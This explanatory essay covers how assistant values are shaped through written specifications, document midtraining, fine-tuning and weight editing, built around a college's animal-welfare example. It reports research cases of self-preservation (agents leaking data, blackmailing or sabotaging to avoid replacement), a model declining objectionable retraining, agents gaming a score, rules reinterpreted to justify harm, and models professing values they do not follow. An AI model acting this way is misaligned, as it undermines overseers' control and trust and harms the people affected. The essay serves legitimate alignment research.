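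Suppose the college writes a paragraph saying that the assistant should count an animal's suffering as a harm whenever its advice affects animals, and explaining why. Constitutional AI would turn the paragraph into corrected answers and ranked pairs of answers, and deliberative alignment would turn it into answers whose reasoning refers to it. The document method would produce imitation farming newsletters and vets' blogs that mention how the assistant handled a question about broiler chickens. All three methods rely on another model to interpret the paragraph, including whether "affects animals" covers a canteen menu.

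The two best-known specifications used to differ considerably in style. The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies heavily on judgement and on explaining its values. In March 2026, the core of OpenAI's Model Spec was still the chain of command, which ranks whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept the firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. It also said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

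### The same examples, two different values

If examples alone don't make clear what a model is meant to learn, explaining the reasons behind them should help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie, and two specifications that justified these preferences. In one the assistant valued things that ordinary people can afford, and in the other it valued things associated with America.

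The researchers generated documents from each specification and trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. When asked about other subjects, the first copy consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

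The college's examples would be ambiguous in the same way. An assistant that recommends perches for hens and more space for pigs might be giving weight to the animals' suffering or anticipating complaints from shoppers. Only the first reason would be likely to extend to farmed fish, since shoppers rarely complain about them. A specification that includes the reason could favour one reading without any examples about fish.

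Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and found a less reliable effect. They pointed out that documents praising America might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. To separate the two effects, they calculated

T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese),

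where T is how strongly the model shows the value. If the documents alone add 0.2 and the cheese conversations alone add nothing, the two together have to add more than 0.2 for the result to be positive. With six models and two values there were twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the model that Li and colleagues had used, the figure was 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, and the second was within the margin of error. Each result came from a single training run. The cheese experiment therefore shows that a specification can decide what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a college shouldn't count on it for its own model.

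### Fewer harmful actions with the same fine-tuning

Li and colleagues got a larger and firmer result on a test of harmful behaviour, in which a model acts as an agent handling a company's email. The agent learns from the messages that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations of one question and one answer, without email or tools.

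This time the researchers started from Qwen models that had already learned to behave as assistants. The table gives the share of test runs in which each model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

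Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these last figures. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got 3% and 11% for the bottom row, with the other rows almost unchanged.

How much the documents help depends on how many examples follow them. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents throughout and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. The models that had read the documents did better at every size, and Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same score. But with very many examples that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3 scored almost zero even without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. The researchers concluded that the method might add little for a developer that does a great deal of reasoning training. The documents seem to help most in cases like that of a college with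 a few thousand examples.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a specification. They wrote three versions based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones until it was as long as the second. They then trained Qwen models on equal amounts of material from each version.

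Both longer versions produced fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. They differed most clearly in policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harm.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules divided into many | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

An assistant might misuse the college's paragraph by citing concern for animals to justify refusing to explain how to cull a diseased flock, and that refusal would prolong the birds' suffering. A reason attached to the rule makes that reading harder to defend. The experiment shows that two specifications that ask for the same behaviour can produce different models, but it covered five rules about one kind of danger, so it doesn't show that reasons always do better than detail.

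### Anthropic's results with Claude

Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from training data for a larger model. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in staged dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers mostly blame its safety training, nearly all of which was conversations without tools. They fine-tuned the model on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in the three dilemmas.

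| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the ethical reasoning made explicit | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice before a final rewrite | – | 19% |

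Every example in the second row showed the assistant doing the right thing in a situation very like the test, but the effect was still small. For the third row, the researchers added instructions about ethics to the prompt when Claude wrote the answers, then removed those instructions before training.

The advice data worked as well as the largest set, though it had only a twenty-eighth as much text and resembled the test much less. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives an opinion. For instance, an engineer at a power company asks whether automated defences against hackers should be allowed to act more often without human approval. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging because the college wants to change advice, but nobody has shown that advice about power grids and advice about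 poultry sheds respond in the same way.

The last two rows come from the same constitution and the same kind of question. Claude first drafted an answer, with instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and revised the answer to match that section more closely. Leaving out this revision raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%.

A large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI character set boundaries or dealt calmly with criticism. In experiments that ran reinforcement learning afterwards, the improvement lasted and the models kept improving.

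Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the models had only memorised the text. Models that recalled the constitution better tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A college that renames its assistant should test it under the new name, because some of the assistant's values may depend on the old one.

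### Traits for Gemini

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tried to reproduce these methods on Gemini 3 Flash, starting from a short list of positive traits. To produce the fine-tuning data, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer difficult questions with the relevant trait in its prompt, then revise the answers in a separate conversation. They also used the list to generate documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, that described Gemini as having the traits.

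The researchers then tested behaviour in situations unlike the training data. They checked, for example, whether a model acting as a therapist would go along with a client's delusions over a long conversation. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, though sometimes only slightly, with little loss of ability. The documents helped on most tests, but only after several weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely damaged the model's abilities.

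Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits before they reliably showed them. The lab also describes a mistake that the college could easily repeat. To teach "appropriate agency", its researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". If every example in the college's dataset gives the assistant a reason to discuss animals, it may learn to discuss them even where they are irrelevant, such as in bread recipes.

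The researchers suggest mixing such examples with ordinary fine-tuning data and searching the whole dataset for patterns that aren't visible in any single example. They also suspect that a specification works better if it explains when a trait should give way to something else, though they didn't test this separately. The college would therefore write down both when to mention animals and when not to.

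### How far the lessons carry

Anthropic's interpretability team has since been less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

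*Teaching Claude Why* contradicts this less directly than it may seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed, on a limited set of tests, that some training data generalises much better than other data, and warned that their tests could miss serious failures. Lindsey's team investigates failures in models already in use, so it sees the cases that such tests missed. On the other side, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved OpenAI's models on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. It also reports that the gains held up under pressure from hostile users.

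Experiments by Baines and colleagues help explain why good and bad reports can both be accurate. They invented a world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a written charter, which means considering qualifications and fairness and ignoring price, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on documents about clerks who followed the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both policies led to the same crew. On new assignments where the policies led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

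Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite its training on the 190 million tokens of documents. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so an auditor who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

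The college will probably face this problem, because next year's syllabus will contain many worked answers that consider only cost, and these could easily make up more than 2% of the examples. However, the charter experiment was an extreme case, because its other examples gave no evidence for either policy. On Li and colleagues' email test, with 2% of the examples reversed, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% if it had not. With 20% reversed, training on the documents no longer kept the rate below the original assistant's.

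A specification also has to cover behaviour that no example shows. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules during fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. All the models learned the first five, whether or not they had read about them. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without worked cases. Similarly, in tests with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of its rules made the models less likely to use the others.

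Reinforcement learning gave Baines and colleagues a different result than it gave Anthropic. When they used it in place of the supervised examples, the charter-trained model's lead over a control shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Kutasov and colleagues had rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also encouraged, while the rewards in the shipping world favoured neither policy. The documents' effect may therefore persist when later training supports it and fade when that training is neutral.

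Most of the shipping results come from single training runs in a simple invented setting, and large developers may have better unpublished methods. Still, together the studies suggest that a specification works best when it explains behaviour that the examples also show, and that a clause with no examples demonstrating it may have little effect.

### What a reader can predict

A reader can learn things from a specification that would be very hard to find in any other form. For example, the Model Spec that OpenAI described in March 2026 includes a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the answer marked as a violation first stresses that such a company needs to be justified ethically. Someone at the college could reasonably infer that a model trained on this document would write a business plan for a broiler farm without mentioning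 the birds' welfare, and that the college's edit would work against what the developer intended.

Such predictions become less certain when two principles conflict. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues stress-tested published specifications with requests that forced models to trade one value against another. When leading models gave very different answers, the cause was often a contradiction in the specification, or wording that allowed several readings. Grove proposed tools to catch such problems as people write, such as a checker for ambiguous language and another for conflicts between departments' documents. He accepted that wording that looks clear can still fail in messy real situations.

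Even a clear clause doesn't guarantee compliance. *SpecEval* (2025) compared models' behavior with their developers' published guidelines and found systematic gaps. OpenAI has since released a set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. OpenAI reports that its models have improved over time, though part of the improvement comes from measuring old models against newer rules.

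Some of the gap between the document and the models' behaviour is deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training can also accidentally teach a model something that contradicts the document, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. The document is therefore a more reliable guide to what OpenAI intends than to what its current models will do.

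A specification that relies on reasons and values may make it harder to predict what should happen in a particular case than a long list of specific rules, where a reader can look up the answer. "Care" could mean bringing up the hens' welfare with a student, or respecting a farmer's decision about their own business. But Li and colleagues found that explanations worked better against policy misuse than extra rules did. OpenAI's October revision may have made the Model Spec better for training and slightly worse for prediction.

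### Why the document is not enough to rebuild the model

An outsider can't build Claude from its constitution. They lack the base model, the computing power, and the equivalent of a compiler, which is the process that turns the text into training data.

That process makes a large difference to the result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, misbehaviour varied between 19% and 1% depending on the final rewrite, even though the constitution stayed the same. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found with their documents about animals that the model that does the writing matters too.

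A model that interprets a specification can change its meaning, as one recent anecdote shows. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would make a model accept correction and retraining, "even in extreme cases". Claude added a clause allowing a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. In later tests, the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it had read, although the method worked for other beliefs. When Lundqvist asked about the clause, Claude acknowledged that it had not been part of the request. This is one person's account of one project, but nobody could have predicted the result from the original instruction alone.

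Even researchers with much more than the document can have trouble repeating the process. Li and colleagues released their trained additions to the weights, nearly 10,000 fine-tuning examples and their evaluation. Baines and colleagues repeated the main experiment with some of the examples reversed, but they still had to rebuild the training code, recreate the mixture of ordinary instructions and generate the reversed examples. Their results matched one figure in the original paper but differed from another, which showed a much higher rate of harmful actions for what should have been the same training.

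For large commercial models, outsiders usually get only the text of the specification. They don't know which model generated training examples from it, what prompts that model received, how many examples came from each clause, or which later training counteracted them. If the developer's assistant ignores the welfare of hens, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is a specification that permits this, examples that never mentioned animals, or a reward for brevity that trained the assistant to omit the relevant sentence.

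### How specifications fare on the six tests

A written specification's great strength is its legibility, especially for finding out what the developer meant. No other form lets a farmer or a student object to a value before training begins. The specification is much weaker on correspondence, because readers can't tell from the text whether the developer trained on it, or how heavily. Compliance tests give some evidence, but a model can comply with a clause for unrelated reasons.

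How far a written specification generalizes depends on what accompanies it. With specifications, values have generalized from cheese to transport and from simple conversations to an email agent, which is further than they have from most sets of examples alone. Specifications have worked less well for rules that had no examples. If the college wants its assistant to consider fish, it should explain why suffering matters and include a few examples about fish.

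A writer can state the limits of a value directly, for instance that bread recipes need no comment on animals. This makes containment easier to ask for than with a reward model trained on comparisons, but the training data can still teach the assistant to overapply a value, as the Gemini researchers found with clarifying questions. Persistence varies even more. The effects survived reinforcement learning at Anthropic, but 2% of contrary examples largely reversed them in the shipping world.

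Parity depends on whether the college wants to edit the developer's specification or write its own. Anyone can reword a public copy of the Model Spec or of Claude's constitution, but only the developer can repeat its own training with the new wording. The college can instead write a few pages about animals, have a strong commercial model turn them into documents and advice, and train its open-weight assistant on the result. At the price estimated earlier, the computing to train a model of about 7 billion weights on 41 million tokens would cost about $3. Writing and checking the material would cost much more, and Google DeepMind's researchers advise people on a budget to save their best model for criticising and rewriting it. This training would add to the finished weights, on top of any effects of the developer's own specification.

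## Model weights: fine-tuning and direct editing

Training data, rewards and specifications all change an assistant by changing its weights, which the college already has. The Open Source Initiative counts weights as part of the preferred form and says that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use its training data. It gives no figures for what they use instead, but earlier experiments fit the claim. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from Meta's finished assistant, Li and colleagues started from finished Qwen models for their email test, and neither team needed the developer's data.

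If the preferred form is whatever people start from, weights are the best candidate of any file. But programmers also open source code, find the relevant line and change it, and people who fine-tune a model don't edit its weights this way.

### Three ways to change the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it takes much more memory than running the model does. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains only a small addition to the weights. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

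W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The editor chooses the rank r, which is small, and α, which sets the strength of the addition. Only B and A change during training, so the number of trained weights is r(d + k) instead of dk.

Some matrices in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, B and A together have 524,288 weights, 3.1% as many. Adapters of that rank on all the main matrices in the model's layers would have about 168 million weights, or 2.1% of the model's total. The college could store the adapters as a separate file and remove them at any time, which is why Hartman compared this kind of fine-tuning to a patch. It could also permanently add them to the original weights.

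Weight arithmetic reuses the results of fine-tuning. The college could train one copy of its assistant on housing plans that consider the hens and another on plans that ignore them, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. Whatever both copies learned, such as the layout of a housing plan, should largely cancel out. The college would then add some multiple of the difference to the assistant:

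new weights = old weights + c × (weights of copy 1 − weights of copy 2).

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that subtracting the weights of one fine-tuned copy of a model from those of another, then adding the difference to the model, can change traits such as sycophancy. It also reports that this change often generalises further than one made by steering activations. Both copies have to start from the same weights, because two networks can store the same computation in a different order, and the difference between their weights would then mean little.

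A network's behaviour does not change in simple proportion to the multiplier c. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) trained pairs of tiny networks, with 322 weights each, to choose between keeping a promise and helping more people. One network in each pair always kept the promise and the other always helped more people. Moving the first network's weights halfway towards the second's changed 60% of its choices, and moving them three-quarters of the way changed 97.5%. Random changes as large as the three-quarter move changed only 2%.

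Locate-and-edit methods need no fine-tuning. They look for the place where a model stores one association, and rewrite it. ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a matrix inside the network as a lookup table. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", the matrix receives a list of numbers, k, and returns another list, v, which helps later layers to produce "Paris". The editor calculates a new list, v*, that would lead to "Rome" instead, and changes the matrix to

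W′ = W + (v* − Wk) × uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*. C summarises the other lists that the matrix usually takes as input, and including it keeps the edit's effect on them small. MEMIT, a later method from largely the same team, spreads many such changes over several layers. Of the three approaches, direct editing is the most like changing a line in a file.

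### Editing one moral judgement at a time

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, tried to rewrite moral judgements the way ROME rewrites facts. They changed the last word of sentences such as "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability", in this case to "self-incrimination". They made 300 such edits to GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, for each of four ethical theories, then checked whether the model still gave each new judgement when the prompt was reworded. The table gives the average share of prompts that produced the new judgement.

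| Prompt | Fine-tuning one layer | LoRA | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited sentence | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same action in other words | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| The same action with another verb | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

ROME did badly in the second row because it ties the edit to the phrase that names the action. An edit to "cheating on an exam" needn't affect "committing academic dishonesty", since the second phrase produces a different k. If the college edited its assistant's judgement of "keeping hens in cages", a student who asked about a three-tier battery system might get the old advice. Ripa and Davies suggest that models may spread moral reasoning more widely across their weights than facts. The experiment can't establish that, because LoRA also differs from ROME in how it makes the change, and completing a sentence is very different from giving advice.

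Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much wider effects. They edited how open-weight chat models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights, would act in a given situation, such as discussing who contributed what to a group project. Both ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning could make the models behave better or worse in that situation. A single edit also raised or lowered the models' accuracy on other moral questions. In Llama 3 8B, the average scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.2 points.

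The college would welcome that reach if an edit about hens also improved the advice on pigs, but would be less pleased if it changed the assistant's answers about euthanasia for human patients, which the same benchmark covers. Huang and colleagues probably got a different result from Ripa and Davies partly because they used newer models and measured overall accuracy, not whether one particular judgement had carried over.

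Another of Ji's experiments shows that a score like that can also rise without the model acquiring the intended priority. A small network answered three questions about a pair of workshops: which one a group should choose, which one kept a promise, and which one helped more people. Ji replaced the weights that identified the first question with those that identified the third. The network then chose the larger group in every conflict, up from none, and still answered the factual questions perfectly. Ji then rescored the answers by a subtler standard, under which the group should keep its promise if breaking it would help only one or two more people. The edited network met that standard in none of those cases, because it now ignored the promise and just reported which group was larger.

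The college could make the same mistake if every question in its test rewarded concern for animals. It should include some questions in which another consideration ought to outweigh that concern, such as one about a farmer who has to cull a diseased flock.

### A character from ten sentences

Fine-tuning has produced better evidence of broad change. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that outsiders can use to give an open-weight assistant a new character, starting from a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous assistant, for example, says that it is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.

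Training has two stages, both using LoRA with a rank of 64. First, a larger model reads the constitution and answers questions in character. The assistant answers the same questions without the constitution, and direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the larger model's answers over its own. Next, the assistant writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, including biographies of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then learns from this material, which fills in details the constitution left out.

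The researchers trained 11 characters in each of three models, with 4 to 8 billion weights. To see what had changed, they told a model to choose one of two traits and answer in that style without revealing its choice, which a judge model then inferred from the answer. Repeating this with about 150 traits produced a ranking of the traits for each model. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on a ten-sentence constitution for a "loving" character, it was 0.87, so the training had overridden much of the difference between the starting models. The models also became less inclined towards opposing traits that the constitution hadn't mentioned.

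Maiya and colleagues compared their fine-tuning method with system prompts and steering vectors by telling each model to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and fine-tuning did best on average. A judge also found the fine-tuned models' answers more coherent.

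| Share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Against steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The model that judged coherence had also been the teacher in the first stage of training, so it may have rated answers similar to its own more highly. Models given the loving character, or the flourishing character, which puts humanity's flourishing first, mostly scored close to the original models on five standard tests of ability. However, Qwen lost about seven points on a test of truthfulness.

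Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes the manner of an answer more than its content. When someone asked where to buy steroids, assistants with several different characters all declined, each in its own tone. The loving character has "a deep love for all living beings", which sounds close to what the college wants, but an assistant trained this way might speak lovingly about hens and still recommend the cheapest cages. The tests didn't cover that kind of advice, so the college would have to compare the housing plans themselves.

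### Hiring an AI to do the training

The college may not employ anyone who knows how to train a model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents could do much of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and built the agents with Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five agents tried to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception, sycophancy or revealing private information, in an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

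The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use one H200 chip for about 30 minutes. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so in 74% of their methods they used text that the target model had written. Several benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a rise from 40% to 70% counted as 0.5. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

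The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case to conversations of up to five turns in which another model tried to provoke the fault. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The college so far has only ANIMA, the test that Brazilek and Tidmarsh used, so it would need to write several more tests before using agents on the problem.

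As a human baseline, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each automated score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

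An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus chip rental. That is less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn for eight hours at the study's rate. The college would still have to supervise the agents, since a monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

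The winning methods also made all ten models worse at following precise instructions, such as a required format, which the headline results don't show. For five of the faults, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each model's drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten is unlikely to be chance. The check on general ability would have rejected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

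In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 write training data, but not new training methods, for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that someone with the right checkpoint and good tests can change a model a lot with very little data. It doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's training, because both scores come from the kind of automated audit that Sonnet was optimising for.

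### How deep an edit goes

A model can repeat a new opinion without using it anywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply a model takes in a false fact, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried to implant these facts with a persuasive system prompt, the recent locate-and-edit method AlphaEdit, and LoRA training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

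The researchers asked the edited models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, tasks that depend on the temperature without mentioning it. They then told the models to question what they had learned, and had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a false fact but rarely affected related tasks. The system prompt affected related tasks, but the models often abandoned the false facts when challenged. The models trained on documents used the false facts in related tasks and usually defended them. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

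Document training instilled facts less reliably when they contradicted basic knowledge. One model, trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied the law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it. Similarly, the clerk in Baines and colleagues' shipping world endorsed the charter in conversation but chose the cheapest crew.

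Slocum and colleagues studied facts and caution that values may behave differently, but their results still offer the college some practical guidance. Concern for hens doesn't contradict anything basic that a model has learned, so document training may work better for it than for the law of gravity. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases. When training left out both the web pages and the marker at the start of each synthetic document, the models brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. This supports Google DeepMind's advice to mix such material with ordinary data.

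### Drift back towards pretraining

An edit that stands up to argument may still not survive more training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a kind of elasticity, which pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining. (Jiaming Ji led this work; the 2026 experiments on promises are by Kai Yi Ji.)

They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the weaker spring stretches further. In the comparison, each body of training text is a spring whose stiffness is its size, so

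size of text 1 × change in fit to text 1 ≈ size of text 2 × change in fit to text 2.

Suppose a model learned from 550 billion tokens in pretraining and 5 million about animals, a ratio of 110,000 to 1. If further training slightly disturbs the model's fit to the pretraining text, the formula predicts that it will disturb the fit to the animal documents 110,000 times as much. The exact figure means little, because the theorem behind the formula relies on simplifying assumptions about how models compress text. But the theorem gives a reason why later training might erase a small edit and leave the model's grammar untouched.

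In one experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models on positive film reviews and then on negative ones. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining.

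Part of this may happen without any pull from pretraining. A model that has learned to give safe answers makes larger errors on unsafe examples, and larger errors generally cause larger changes to the weights. That could explain the speed of the decline, but not why the models with more safety training finished lower. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the second round of training directly opposed the first, whereas a new syllabus would mostly be neutral about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment is a better guide to what would happen to the college's edit, and its result is discouraging, since unrelated instructions erased much of the effect.

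*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends Ji and colleagues' theory to individual examples and reports that some trigger the reversion more than others. If the same is true of values, the college might be able to reduce the reversion by finding the most damaging parts of the new syllabus and rewriting them before training.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new examples look harmless, so the college should repeat its safety tests after every update.

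Direct edits have a different problem with persistence, because each new edit can damage earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT slowly lost earlier edits and some of their general ability, then suddenly became almost useless. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a corrected version of ROME preserves general ability over thousands of edits, so ROME's original implementation caused some of the collapse. But a model can keep its general ability and still lose the edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that after 1,000 consecutive edits, a restricted form of fine-tuning produced the intended answer 40.5% of the time under realistic testing, while the other methods averaged 9.3%.

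A single fact may need only one edit, but a concern for animals would need a separate edit for every species, housing system and dish the college could think of. The methods closest to editing a line of code are therefore least reliable when making as many edits as a value requires.

### Changed but not read

Fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to understand what the weights do. The training program only has to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would make the desired answer more or less likely, and it can do this for billions of weights.

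Ji built a model that shows what a readable value would look like. The model gives each workshop a score equal to the number of people it helps, plus a bonus if the group has promised to run it. In training, it learned a bonus of about 12.04 for an ordinary promise and 24.07 for a formal pledge. From these weights, anyone can predict that the model will break an ordinary promise only to help at least 13 more people. Ji changed the bonuses to 2.5 and 4.5, so that helping three more people should outweigh a promise and helping five more should outweigh a pledge. The edited model followed the new rule in every large-gap case involving a promise and in 83.3% of those involving a pledge. Its failures came from misreading the number of people, which it sometimes confused with a room number.

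The model has those two weights because Ji designed it to have them. Nobody has found a weight in an ordinary language model that sets how much a hen's suffering counts, and there may not be one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has split the weights of a small language model into simpler pieces and used those pieces to edit the model's behaviour without training. That model has 67 million weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many.

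AI agents haven't closed the gap either. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave them 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing or writing the weights of other networks. The best agents could work out what small networks did and write working control programs directly as weights. They couldn't yet repair language models, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *IWIBench* (2026) has agents edit Gemma 3 4B without gradient-based training. Its goals include suppressing a word or changing its meaning, which are both much simpler than changing a value.

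People can study source code in the same form they edit, but they need more than a model's weights to understand what an edit was meant to do. Suppose the college passes its edited assistant to another college. The recipient can run it and train it further, but can't learn from 168 million adapter weights what the first college wanted for its hens, or whether it also slipped in a preference for one brand of feed. The recipient could learn far more from the documents and examples used to make the adapter.

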